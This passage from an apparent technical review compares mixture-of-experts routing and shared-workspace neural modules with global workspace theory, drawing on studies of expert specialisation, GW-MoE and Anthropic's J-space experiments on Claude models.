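In expert-choice routing, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, tokens compete for places by design. Each expert has a fixed number of places, and the tokens with the highest scores for that expert fill them. The table compares expert-choice routing with top-1 routing for four tokens and two experts. Under expert choice, each expert has two places.

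| Token | Score for expert 1 | Score for expert 2 | Top-1 routing | Expert-choice routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | Expert 1 | Expert 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | Expert 1 | Both experts |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | Expert 1 | Neither |

Top-1 routing sends all four tokens to expert 1 and leaves expert 2 idle. Expert choice fills both experts exactly, so it needs no balancing penalty. However, the number of experts per token varies, and token D gets none.

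In ordinary routing, experts compete to process a given token. Expert-choice routing is closer to global workspace theory, where contents compete for a place in the workspace. But expert choice holds a separate competition for each expert, so token B can win a place in one expert while token A wins a place in another. A winning token gets more processing but does not enter a common memory. Token D lost only because of the tokens it competed against, and would have won a place in both experts against three weaker ones.

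Expert choice has a drawback for language models. They produce text one token at a time, but the router cannot tell whether a token is among the top scorers in a passage until it has the rest of the passage. Sun and colleagues' threshold method, described earlier, avoids this by comparing each token's score with a cut-off estimated during training.

### What experts specialise in

The standard method does not assign subjects to experts, despite their name. Any specialisation emerges as the router and the experts learn together. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired AI, argues that mixtures of experts mirror a brain whose regions specialise in different functions. Researchers have disagreed about what specialisation emerges. Some find experts that prefer broad domains such as biology or computer code, while others find that routing mostly follows the token's identity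 or grammatical role.

*Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) illustrates the domain view for models that process both images and text. It compares how often each expert is active on school mathematics problems and on general instructions. The experts that are more active on mathematics cluster in the middle layers, while those more active on images cluster in the early and final layers, with little overlap between the two groups. However, these activation frequencies are also consistent with the rival view. Mathematics problems contain many digits and operators, so an expert that responds to number tokens would look like a mathematics expert on this measure.

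Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks and that both camps are partly wrong. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to write a one-sentence description of every expert in 14 layers of three models. Gemini based each description on the 20 passages where the expert contributed most and on the words that the expert's output made more likely. The researchers then tested whether Gemini could use each description to tell 10 new passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

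Many of the descriptions are very specific. One expert in an early layer of OLMoE, an open research model, completes chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine". Another, in a later layer, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. A few experts specialize in a domain, including one that works mostly on patents and legal documents, but Herbst and colleagues found these less typical than experts that perform a narrow operation.

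They then tested whether the experts influence the output as described. They picked 30 experts from three layers of OLMoE and wrote 20 test sentences for each. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert being tested should respond at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert contributed more to the target word than any other in its layer, or was among the eight largest contributors. The router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time on sentences written for other experts.

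These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so any selected expert that contributes positively is automatically among the top eight. Random routing would leave out a given expert on 87.5 per cent of tokens, so the 80 per cent figure is unremarkable. The evidence is the contrast with the matching sentences, where the router consistently selected the expert. The method also estimates each expert's direct contribution arithmetically, rather than removing the expert and testing the model without it.

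Herbst and colleagues support their view by measuring how specialised the experts are. They sorted the model's vocabulary into groups, from 10 broad ones to 5,000 narrow ones, and measured how far the words promoted by each expert differed from the average for its layer. The difference rose sharply in late layers and was much larger for the narrow groups. Some of the gap between narrow and broad groups is built into the measure, because dividing a group into smaller ones can increase this kind of difference but never reduce it. The rise in late layers is more informative because it appears when the grouping stays the same.

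Sparse routing may also make individual neurons easier to interpret. Herbst and colleagues compared mixtures of experts with ordinary models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and programming constructs, and tested how well a single neuron could indicate each one. Neurons in experts did better, even when the ordinary model used seven times as many parameters per token. The advantage was larger in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. However, the comparison used the best result from any expert in any layer, and an ordinary model has only one feed-forward network per layer, so the mixtures had more chances to do well.

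### Specialisation that crosses expert boundaries

An expert may also be the wrong unit to examine. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for domains at the level of neurons in six models. They collected nine groups of 128 documents, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and split each group in half. They calculated how much each neuron added to the residual stream, using its activity, its output weights and its expert's gate value. For each group, they then selected the 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer that added the most.

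The top sets of neurons differed by domain. Sets from the same group, such as two from different mathematics texts, overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, depending on the model. Sets from different groups, such as mathematics and medicine, overlapped by only 15 to 24 per cent. Two random sets would overlap by about 6 per cent. Most of the gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained when Zhou and colleagues looked only at types of token that occur in every group, so differences in vocabulary don't explain it all.

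The top neurons also depended on the format of the text. Within the same subject, the top neurons for multiple-choice questions and for free text overlapped by 35 per cent on average, well below the overlap between two samples in the same format. A set of "medical" neurons therefore also reflects the task the model has to perform on the medical text, which fits Herbst and colleagues' emphasis on tasks.

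Zhou and colleagues found that these domain neurons are spread unevenly over experts that also serve other domains. For each domain, they identified the experts that held more than their share of the neurons selected for that domain alone. These experts made up 13 to 23 per cent of the total and held 66 to 83 per cent of those neurons. The router also sent them a larger share of tokens from their own domain than from others, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3 but by less than 4 in an older Qwen model.

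Both sides of the dispute could therefore have described the same models accurately. Routers do have domain preferences, as one camp reported, but most experts contain neurons for several domains, so their routing records look mixed. The link between an expert's neurons and the tokens routed to it is moderate, with median rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.67 across the six models. Part of this correlation arises because experts that process more tokens accumulate higher neuron scores. After Zhou and colleagues corrected for this, the correlations fell to 0.16–0.38.

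They also followed three families of models through training. The ranking of experts by importance stabilized fairly early, but the ranking of neurons kept changing between checkpoints. An expert can thus keep its rank in a layer while the relative importance of its neurons changes. During post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, the neuron rankings hardly changed.

### Experts trained to match brain networks

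Designers can train experts to specialise instead of waiting for specialisation to emerge. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built language models with four experts per layer, each named after the function of a brain network. The language expert corresponds to the brain's language network, and the logic expert to the multiple demand network, which becomes more active as problems get harder. The social expert corresponds to the theory of mind network, which supports reasoning about other people's thoughts, and the world expert to the default mode network, which is active during memory and imagination.

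They started from existing language models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters and copied each layer four times. Each expert is therefore a whole transformer layer with its own attention, and the router assigns each token to one expert at each layer. Training then had three stages:

1. The experts learned from 3,055 worked examples of reasoning. Another language model, GPT-4o, had labelled each sentence with one of the four functions, and the label determined which expert processed the sentence's tokens.
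2. The router learned to assign tokens on the same examples while everything else stayed fixed.
3. The whole model trained on about 939,000 general examples without labels.

The experts stayed specialised through the third stage, even though nothing in that stage enforced it. Arithmetic problems went mainly to the logic expert and social situations to the social expert. Early layers used the language expert for every subject, and later layers increasingly used the others. People had independently rated 1,000 short sentences for how much each was about someone's mental state, and these ratings correlated at 0.7 with the router's preference for the social expert.

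AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the experts one at a time to test whether they matter to the model's behaviour. Without the logic expert, accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, fell substantially. Without the social expert, it rose slightly, so that expert had apparently been interfering. Removing the language expert caused large losses on most tests. On BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the effects were less clear, and several experts seemed to contribute to the same task.

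Removing an expert gives stronger evidence of its role than routing records do, because it shows what the model cannot do without that expert. In the group's online demo, the *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*, disabling an expert sends its tokens to the remaining ones. If the benchmark tests worked the same way, the fall in mathematics scores means the other experts could not take over the logic expert's work.

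AlKhamissi and colleagues also applied a method from neuroscience to their models. Researchers locate a brain network by comparing a person's brain activity on two sets of stimuli, such as sentences and lists of nonsense words. In the models, the same comparisons identified the logic expert well. They identified the social expert less well, possibly because that comparison uses only ten pairs of stimuli. The language comparison identified the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The correspondence with brain networks is therefore partial, and it covers only which inputs engage each part, not how the parts interact.

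On GSM8K, the version based on a 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.2 per cent, slightly below the 58.0 per cent of an ordinary model with similar training. A model with the same four-expert design but no labelled first stage scored 51.6 per cent.

These experts specialise because they were trained with labels specifying what each one should learn, so the result does not show that ordinary mixtures develop the same structure. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried their training method on the standard design, in which experts share attention and differ only in their feed-forward networks. It worked in a model with 1 billion parameters but failed in models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion. Specialisation by broad cognitive function therefore seems possible but not automatic in a mixture of experts, and in the larger models it depended on each expert having its own attention.

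### Whether experts are specialised modules

Experts meet the minimal definition of a module, since each has its own parameters and can run alongside the others. Herbst and colleagues also treat each expert as having a describable function. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this is too simple, at least for functions as broad as "mathematics", because the relevant neurons are spread across many experts that also do other work. Requiring perfect separation would be too strict, though, since AlKhamissi and colleagues' logic expert is clearly specialised even though some reasoning tasks draw on several experts.

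An expert's role is also local to its layer. Expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next unless the designer links them, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did with their labels. A standard mixture has separate experts at different depths that handle particular steps, rather than a single "LaTeX module" that a workspace could use. These experts are smaller and more scattered than the specialists in Baars's theory, which recognise faces or parse sentences.

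The larger difference is that Baars's specialists work first and their outputs then compete for the workspace, whereas a standard router selects experts from the token's vector before any routed expert has run. Experts that aren't selected never process the token. Liu and colleagues' routing-free design is a partial exception, because each expert computes an initial response that determines whether it continues. AlKhamissi and colleagues' experts also do some work on tokens assigned to other experts, because each computes its own attention keys and values for all earlier tokens.

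An expert in a standard mixture also keeps no state between tokens. Its contribution to a token survives only in that token's residual stream. It is therefore more like a specialised tool that the router applies to a token than a continuously running process with its own content to submit.

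## Whether routing a token to experts broadcasts anything

A router selects the few experts that will process a token. In global workspace theory, by contrast, the processors are already in place, and the competition determines which content they all receive. Routing is like a hospital receptionist sending a patient to the heart clinic, while a workspace broadcast is like a loudspeaker announcement to every department.

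The argument that routing does not broadcast follows from this difference:

1. A workspace selects a content and makes it available to many processors.
2. A router selects a few processors for a content that it has already received.
3. Nothing in the routing step makes the result available to the experts that the router left out.
4. Routing is therefore selection without broadcast.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *GW-MoE*, compare experts to the brain's specialised modules but concede that a mixture of experts has "no component similar to the global workspace". Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, draw a related distinction by listing a densely connected set of experts and an orchestration layer as separate requirements for a genuinely intelligent system. They also call for a salience mechanism that promotes only a fraction of a constantly active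 background to deliberate processing. On this scheme, a model could have hundreds of experts and still lack a mechanism that selects content for deliberate processing. The paper proposes criteria and reports no implemented system, so it supports the distinction but is not evidence about how existing models behave.

### Whether scoring every expert is a kind of broadcast

The premise about workspaces restates the theory's account of broadcast, in which every processor can read the content but not every processor has to act on it. For example, a person who hears the word "France" may recall the country's capital, while the circuits that maintain balance do not respond to the word.

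A standard router scores every expert, but the scoring happens inside the router and does not use the experts' own weights. It is therefore misleading to describe routing as offering the token to all the experts and having the best-matched few respond.

The term "broadcast" fits Liu and colleagues' routing-free design better, because every expert there starts processing the token. But this happens to every token, so none has been selected over the others. Shared experts don't broadcast either, because each one receives many contents, whereas a broadcast sends one content to many processors.

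### Choosing a content by choosing an expert

The premise about routers is true of standard top-k routing, although a router does select content indirectly, because its choice of expert determines what enters the residual stream. For example, if expert 1 would add grammatical information to a token's vector and expert 2 would add geographical information, a router that chooses expert 2 also causes geographical information to be added.

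However, the router makes this choice before either expert has produced anything, so the two contributions never compete. Each choice also affects only one token, so a text of 1,000 tokens leads to 1,000 separate selections at each layer. Content that enters a workspace keeps other content out, but one token's selection doesn't limit another's unless the experts run out of capacity.

Expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens, is an exception to the premise because tokens do compete there. It can even produce something like a broadcast. Suppose a layer has 64 tokens and 8 experts with 8 places each. If every expert ranked the same 8 tokens highest, those tokens would win all 64 places, and each would reach every expert. The other 56 tokens would get no processing from the layer.

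Nothing in the method encourages agreement among the eight rankings, since having many experts is useful only if they rank differently. Even if the rankings did agree, the next layer would start eight new competitions.

### Sending uncertain tokens to every expert

*GW-MoE* takes its name from the global workspace and does send some tokens to all the experts in a layer. Wu and colleagues start from the observation that routers are often undecided. They measure indecision with entropy, calculated from the softmax weights *g* that the router gives to all *N* experts:

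*H* = −sum of *g*ᵢ · log *g*ᵢ

Entropy *H* is 0 when one expert has all the weight and log *N* when every expert has the same weight. Dividing *H* by log *N* puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The four-candidate example from earlier, with weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, scores 0.73. In the first layer of JetMoE-8B, a model with 8 experts per layer, the average token scored 0.94. The average was 0.79 for Mixtral and 0.88 for a DeepSeek model.

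Wu and colleagues then tested whether top-k routing selects poor experts when the router's entropy is high. In JetMoE's last layer, they assigned random experts to tokens whose entropy exceeded 2.0, where the maximum for 8 experts is 2.08. Scores on three benchmarks rose by 10 to 20 per cent of their original value, so top-k selection did worse than chance for the most uncertain tokens, at least in that layer. When the same proportion of arbitrary tokens went to random experts, scores fell by 14 to 41 per cent.

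Their remedy applies only during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They set a threshold near the top 5 per cent of entropy values. A token above it goes to all the experts, and the layer adds up the experts' outputs using the router's weights. Other tokens go to the usual top *k*. To limit computation, they cap how many tokens per batch can go to every expert. After fine-tuning, every token uses ordinary top-*k* routing again.

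The gains were small. On GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, the average score of a model with 650 million parameters rose from 83.32 to 83.85. About four fifths of that gain came from a 3.4-point rise on one task, RTE, and scores on two tasks fell slightly. JetMoE improved from 26.1 to 27.2 on school mathematics problems and from 30.5 to 32.3 on writing code. All these figures are averages of three runs.

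Another experiment gives clearer evidence of what the method does. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with and without the method, then sent uncertain tokens to random experts in every layer. This lowered the ordinary model's score by 3.07 points and the *GW-MoE* model's by 0.78. All the experts in the *GW-MoE* model seem to have learned something about handling these tokens, so it matters less which one receives them.

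This method differs from workspace broadcast in three ways. First, it changes the experts' weights, which affects how they process future tokens, whereas a broadcast makes a current content available for current processing. Second, the experts receive the original token rather than each other's results. Third, a token is sent to all the experts because the routing is uncertain, while a content enters a workspace by winning a competition with other contents. In JetMoE, the tokens most often sent to all the experts were articles, prepositions, conjunctions, punctuation marks and a few very common words.

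Wu and colleagues also tried sending uncertain tokens to every expert at inference. This is closer to a broadcast, because the same content reaches every expert in the layer at once. It lowered the GLUE average from 83.85 to 83.70 and slightly reduced the scores on all three other datasets. It might work better in a model trained that way from the start, but they did not try this.

### Where an expert's output can go

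The selected experts' output enters the residual stream and can pass from there to later layers, so the premise that unselected experts never get the result may be wrong.

When an expert in layer 10 processes the token at position 5, layers 11 and above can use its output at that position, and their attention can carry it to later positions. The output cannot reach layer 10 at any position, because attention in layer 10 reads what each position contained on entering the layer, before the expert ran. The layer 10 experts that the router did not select therefore never receive the result inside the network. They can receive its effects only if the model generates a token that depends on it, since that token then enters the first layer as new input.

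So the premise holds for the experts in the same layer. But the output can reach many other components, and a pathway from one writer to many readers could support a broadcast, depending on whether those readers can use the same content for different purposes.

### The J-space in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) offer the most detailed evidence that language models can form a global workspace, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They searched inside Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, for contents that the model could put into words, by analogy with verbal reports in human experiments.

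Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects what the model is inclined to output. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. For each layer *ℓ*, they computed

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *ℓ*, position *t*)

where *h* is the residual stream and *t*′ is either *t* or any later position. The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. It matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever it happens to be doing with that word in the prompt.

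The model scores each word in its vocabulary by comparing its final vector with a readout vector *u* for that word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the J-lens vector for a word as *v* = *J*ᵀ*u* and proves that, to a first approximation, *v* is the direction that raises the word's score fastest on average. Suppose *J* halves the first entry of a two-entry vector and doubles the second, and *u* is (1, 1). Then *v* is (0.5, 2), so adding 0.1 to the second entry at the earlier layer raises the word's score by about 0.2.

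The J-space is the set of vectors you can make by adding together positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Its directions lie in the same residual stream as everything else the model represents, not in separate neurons or a separate memory. The J-space part accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in that stream.

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on output, so it would be unsurprising if they affected what the model says. Testing whether other computations also use them would be more informative.

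### Swapping and removing contents

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped two concepts inside the network. They measured how much of the residual stream lay along each concept's J-lens vector, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. In a simplified case where the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are the first two axes, the swap turns a residual stream of (0.9, 0.1, 2.0) into (0.1, 0.9, 2.0).

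Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens finds "spider" in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When "spider" is swapped for another animal in those layers, the model answers 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the "spider" vector already contains some of the answer "8".

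They also checked whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. They built each concept's vector without the J-lens, by averaging the model's activity on prompts about the concept, and then split it into a J-space part and a remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five when asked to name its choice | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
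| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder contained most of each concept's variation, about 93 per cent in the naming test, but had much less effect. Most of that effect disappeared when the J-space could not change, so the remainder seems to have worked by altering the J-space at later layers.

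The closest test of broadcast applied the same swap to different questions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent with China's. They extended this to 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Several computations can therefore read the same content, but the swap often failed. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They mostly failed where the original concept had barely been present in the J-space, so the model may handle small numbers elsewhere or represent them in a form that the J-lens misses.

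Some computations did not use the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The theory predicts this for well-practised processes, which run without the workspace.

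Finally, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Over the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given passage were almost unaffected. Performance on summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, as expected if written text can replace contents held internally.

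### How much it holds and how widely it connects

A workspace should hold little at a time. To estimate the capacity of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to a reconstruction of the residual stream until another one improved it no more than a random vector would. The median capacity in the middle layers was about 25 vectors.

Twenty-five active vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several related words can express the same idea. The researchers therefore had the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared in the J-space at any comma, and only one or two in a single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read only the first few, so it was evidently representing the category. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few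 words.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model's weights and found that feed-forward networks in the middle layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. The output directions of individual neurons got no such boost. They also identified the 1 per cent of attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that copied J-lens vectors across tokens most strongly and faithfully. With these heads disabled, the model reported a concept that the researchers had injected into its activity in 9 per cent of trials, down from 54 per cent. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate. Disabling the selected heads changed the model's top prediction for the next word at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

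The swaps and the wiring make a good case that the network has a limited set of contents that many of its parts can use. They do not show that the parts that read these contents are specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of this. The broadcast also runs only forward through the layers and does not return to the circuits that produced the content. In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has found, but they remain unsure about parts of the case for a workspace.

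### A sharp choice between two countries

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of ignition. They filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' input vectors, varying the blend from entirely one country to entirely the other. Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, they measured how close the residual stream at that position was to its value for each unblended country.

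In the early layers, the measure changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other as the blend changed. With the most ambiguous blends, some sentences ended up at one country and some at the other, with few in between. Clear inputs appeared in the J-space some layers before ambiguous ones did.

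This goes beyond what a top-k router does, because the winning interpretation becomes more distinct from layer to layer. Such amplification doesn't require feedback. Applying the S-shaped curve used earlier for the self-exciting unit four times in a row, with no loop, turns inputs of 0.45 and 0.55 into about 0.01 and 0.99. Gurnee and colleagues note more generally that a stack of layers can imitate a recurrent network for as many steps as it has layers. After that, the content remains available because attention can retrieve it, whereas in the brain the activity sustains itself.

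The experiment also tests only part of the all-or-none claim. Every blend contained a country, so the choice was between two contents, as in the earlier contest between A and B. The experiment did not test whether a country that is too faint stays out. The two clusters came from different sentences, while Sergent and colleagues found theirs across repeated presentations of identical sounds. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether entry to the J-space resembles ignition, and Dehaene and Naccache consider ignition not yet fully demonstrated in the J-space.

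### The same pathway without a router

Even if the J-space is a broadcast, the router does not produce it. J-space contents spread through the residual stream and attention, and dense models have both, although they have no router. The J-lens needs only a residual stream and a vocabulary, not experts. Mixture-of-experts models usually leave attention unchanged, including the heads that relay contents between tokens.

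The objection from the residual stream therefore limits the scope of the original argument without refuting it. A mixture-of-experts model may broadcast even though its routing step doesn't. Engineers know exactly how a router selects experts, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, says the mechanism that decides what enters the J-space is unknown.

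Routing could still strengthen or weaken a broadcast that other parts of the model carry out. In a mixture of experts, only the selected experts read the residual stream at each layer. Which experts run matters little if nearly all of them can use the "France" vector. But if only a few can, the vector is useful only when the router picks them, and it effectively reaches less of the model than it would in a dense one. Specialised experts might also gain more from a common format, because each depends on results from others that work differently.

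Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training a mixture-of-experts model and two dense models on the same text, one dense model with the same number of active parameters as the mixture and one with the same total. They would then repeat the France–China swaps, the capacity estimate and the ablations on all three. Similar results would suggest that sparse routing adds nothing to the broadcast. Weaker results for the mixture would suggest that the broadcast reaches fewer parts of the model. Stronger results would mean that training with a router helps a workspace form, although the router would still send each token to only a few experts.

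It is unclear whether anyone has run this comparison. Herbst and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models, but they studied how well single neurons indicate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the J-space depends on a model's size and architecture. Anthropic has released its code and an interactive demonstration on open-weight models, so the tools are available. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has also replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

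The same models would allow a test that has no equivalent in a dense network. The router also reads the residual stream, so researchers could swap "France" for "China" and see whether it then selects different experts. If it did, a content in the J-space would be influencing which experts process it next. The router would then be one of the readers of a broadcast, and would partly control which experts can use the content.

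## How modules compete to write to workspace slots

A module in a shared-workspace model, unlike a standard expert, keeps its own state, so it has content to submit to the common memory. The design grew out of an earlier one that had the same kind of module but no common memory.

### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and passes its state from each step to the next. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, divided such a network into several small modules, each with its own state and learned weights. They hoped that separate modules would learn separate processes, such as the motions of two balls that affect each other only when they collide.

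At each step the modules compete to read the input, a list of vectors to which the model adds a "null" vector of zeros. Each module computes a query from its state, matches it against a key for every vector in the list, and turns the scores into attention weights with softmax. The model then selects the *k* modules that give the least attention to the null vector.

The null vector's key is also zero, so its score is always zero. If there is only one real input vector and a module gives it a score of *s*, the module's attention weight on it is exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + 1). The table gives this weight for four modules, before and after every score drops by 3.

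| Module | Score for the input | Attention to the input | Attention after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

With *k* = 2, modules 1 and 2 win both times, even though every module gives most of its attention to the null vector after the drop. The null vector has a fixed score, as an empty option needs, but it isn't a candidate for selection, so two modules always win. It only reduces how much of the input they take in. After the drop, module 2 would update its state with 8 per cent of the input's value.

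The winning modules update their states with a standard recurrent unit, and the losing modules keep theirs unchanged. A module's state determines its next query, so what a losing module has stored affects which inputs it can win later. Unlike an expert that a router leaves out, a losing module can also still learn, because the error signal passes back through its unchanged state to the steps at which it was active.

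After updating, each active module uses attention to read from all the modules, including the inactive ones. Goyal and colleagues reason that an inactive module is unrelated to the current input but may store context that an active one needs. Inactive modules can't read from the others until they win a place themselves, so information flows from inactive modules to active ones, the opposite direction to a broadcast.

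### From pairwise messages to a common memory

In their 2021 model, Goyal and colleagues replaced this pairwise exchange with a shared workspace. In their driving example, one module might monitor the car's position in its lane, another might adjust the steering, and others might raise an alert at a loud noise or a child in the street. Any module's alert has to be able to override the default behaviour of the others. If modules communicate only in pairs, each pair has to learn how to exchange messages, whereas a shared workspace forces all modules to use one format.

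Using a workspace also saves computation. In one test, the researchers cut images into 256 patches, treated each patch as a module, and used a workspace with 8 slots. Comparing every patch with every other requires computing about 65,500 scores, while writing to the slots and reading from them requires about 4,100.

In the transformer versions, each position in the input, such as a patch, counts as a module. Positions have their own states but share the same weights, so they all apply the same function to different contents. Calling a patch a "specialist", as the paper does, therefore stretches the term. The recurrent versions are closer to Baars's theory because each module has its own weights, as in the 2019 model.

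### Writing to a slot

The model works in stages, which are time steps in a recurrent network and layers in a transformer. At each stage, the modules write to the slots and then read from them.

Let *M* be a matrix with one row per slot and *R* a matrix with one row per module. The model multiplies *M* by a learned matrix to get queries *Q*, and multiplies *R* by two others to get keys *K* and values *V*. The write step is then

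*U* = softmax(*Q* · *K*ᵀ / √*d*) · *V*

where *d* is the length of a key and each row of *U* is the new content offered to one slot. The softmax runs separately for each slot, so the modules compete for shares of that slot. Since the queries come from the slots, a slot's present content influences which modules can write to it next.

The table shows the competition for a single slot, with and without top-2 selection. The values are invented two-entry vectors.

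| Module | Write score | Soft weight | Top-2 weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.73 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.27 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | (0, −1) |

Under soft competition, all four modules contribute, and the slot receives (0.56, 0.20). Under top-2, only modules 1 and 2 contribute, and the slot receives (0.73, 0.27), a blend of their outputs that matches neither one.

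Goyal and colleagues count blending as an advantage, because a module that reads the slot gets a message involving more than two modules at once. Blending fits global workspace theory less well. In the theory, several processors can enter the workspace together as a coalition, but they support the same content, whereas the write step can blend conflicting values. If module 2's value were (−1, 0), the slot would receive (0.46, 0), a weakened version of module 1's message. Setting *k* to 1 would prevent blending within a slot, although different slots could still take different winners.

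With several slots, "the top *k*" is also ambiguous. Each slot produces its own scores, so four slots with *k* = 2 could admit up to eight different modules. But the paper refers to a single set of selected modules and doesn't explain how the scores from different slots are combined to choose it. In any case, the number of slots and the number of writers are separate limits. In a test on tracking objects in video, for example, five modules could write to eight slots.

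### Input and forget gates

Winning the competition doesn't guarantee a place in the slot. In an appendix, Goyal and colleagues add two gates, which they take from an earlier memory network:

new *M* = *I* × tanh(*U*) + *F* × old *M*

The multiplication is entry by entry, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The input gate *I* sets how much of the new content goes in, and the forget gate *F* sets how much of the old content stays. The model computes both gates from the slot's old content and an average over the modules' inputs, using a learned matrix for each gate and then a sigmoid, which puts every entry between 0 and 1. The gates don't have to sum to one, so a slot can keep its old content while adding new content, or keep little of the old and add little of the new.

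Suppose the slot holds (0.5, −0.4) and the top-2 winners send it (0.73, 0.27), which tanh reduces to (0.62, 0.26). With *I* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.2 for both entries, the slot ends up at (0.66, 0.16), which is mostly the new message. With *I* = 0.1 and *F* = 0.9, it ends up at (0.51, −0.33), close to where it started. Modules 1 and 2 win in both cases, but in the second they have hardly any effect. Unlike top-k, the gates can suppress a message from modules that have already won the competition, though they can't block it completely because a sigmoid never reaches zero.

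The gates also let unselected modules influence the write, because the average that helps set the gates covers the inputs to all the modules. A module outside the top k has a write weight of zero and sends no message to the slot, but its input can still change how much of the selected modules' message gets in.

### Where the hard choice falls

The paper describes two ways to choose which modules write to the slots. In the main text, as in the example above, the slots select the modules. The model ranks the modules by write score and lets the *k* highest-scoring ones write.

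In the paper's Algorithm 1, for recurrent modules, the choice comes earlier:

1. Each module matches its state against the current input. The model selects those with the highest attention, much as in the 2019 design.
2. The selected modules update their states, and the others keep theirs.
3. Each selected module submits a message, consisting of the information it took from the input, scaled by its attention.
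4. The slots attend to these messages, and to the old slots, by ordinary softmax.

Top-k selection therefore depends on how well each module matches the input, not on the slots. Softmax then gives every selected module at least a small share of every slot.

The old slots also compete in this version. If a model has one slot, and the slot's query gives a score of 2 to its old content and scores of 1 and 0 to two new messages, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The old content therefore keeps two thirds of the slot even before the gates apply. With more than one slot, each can also copy content from the others.

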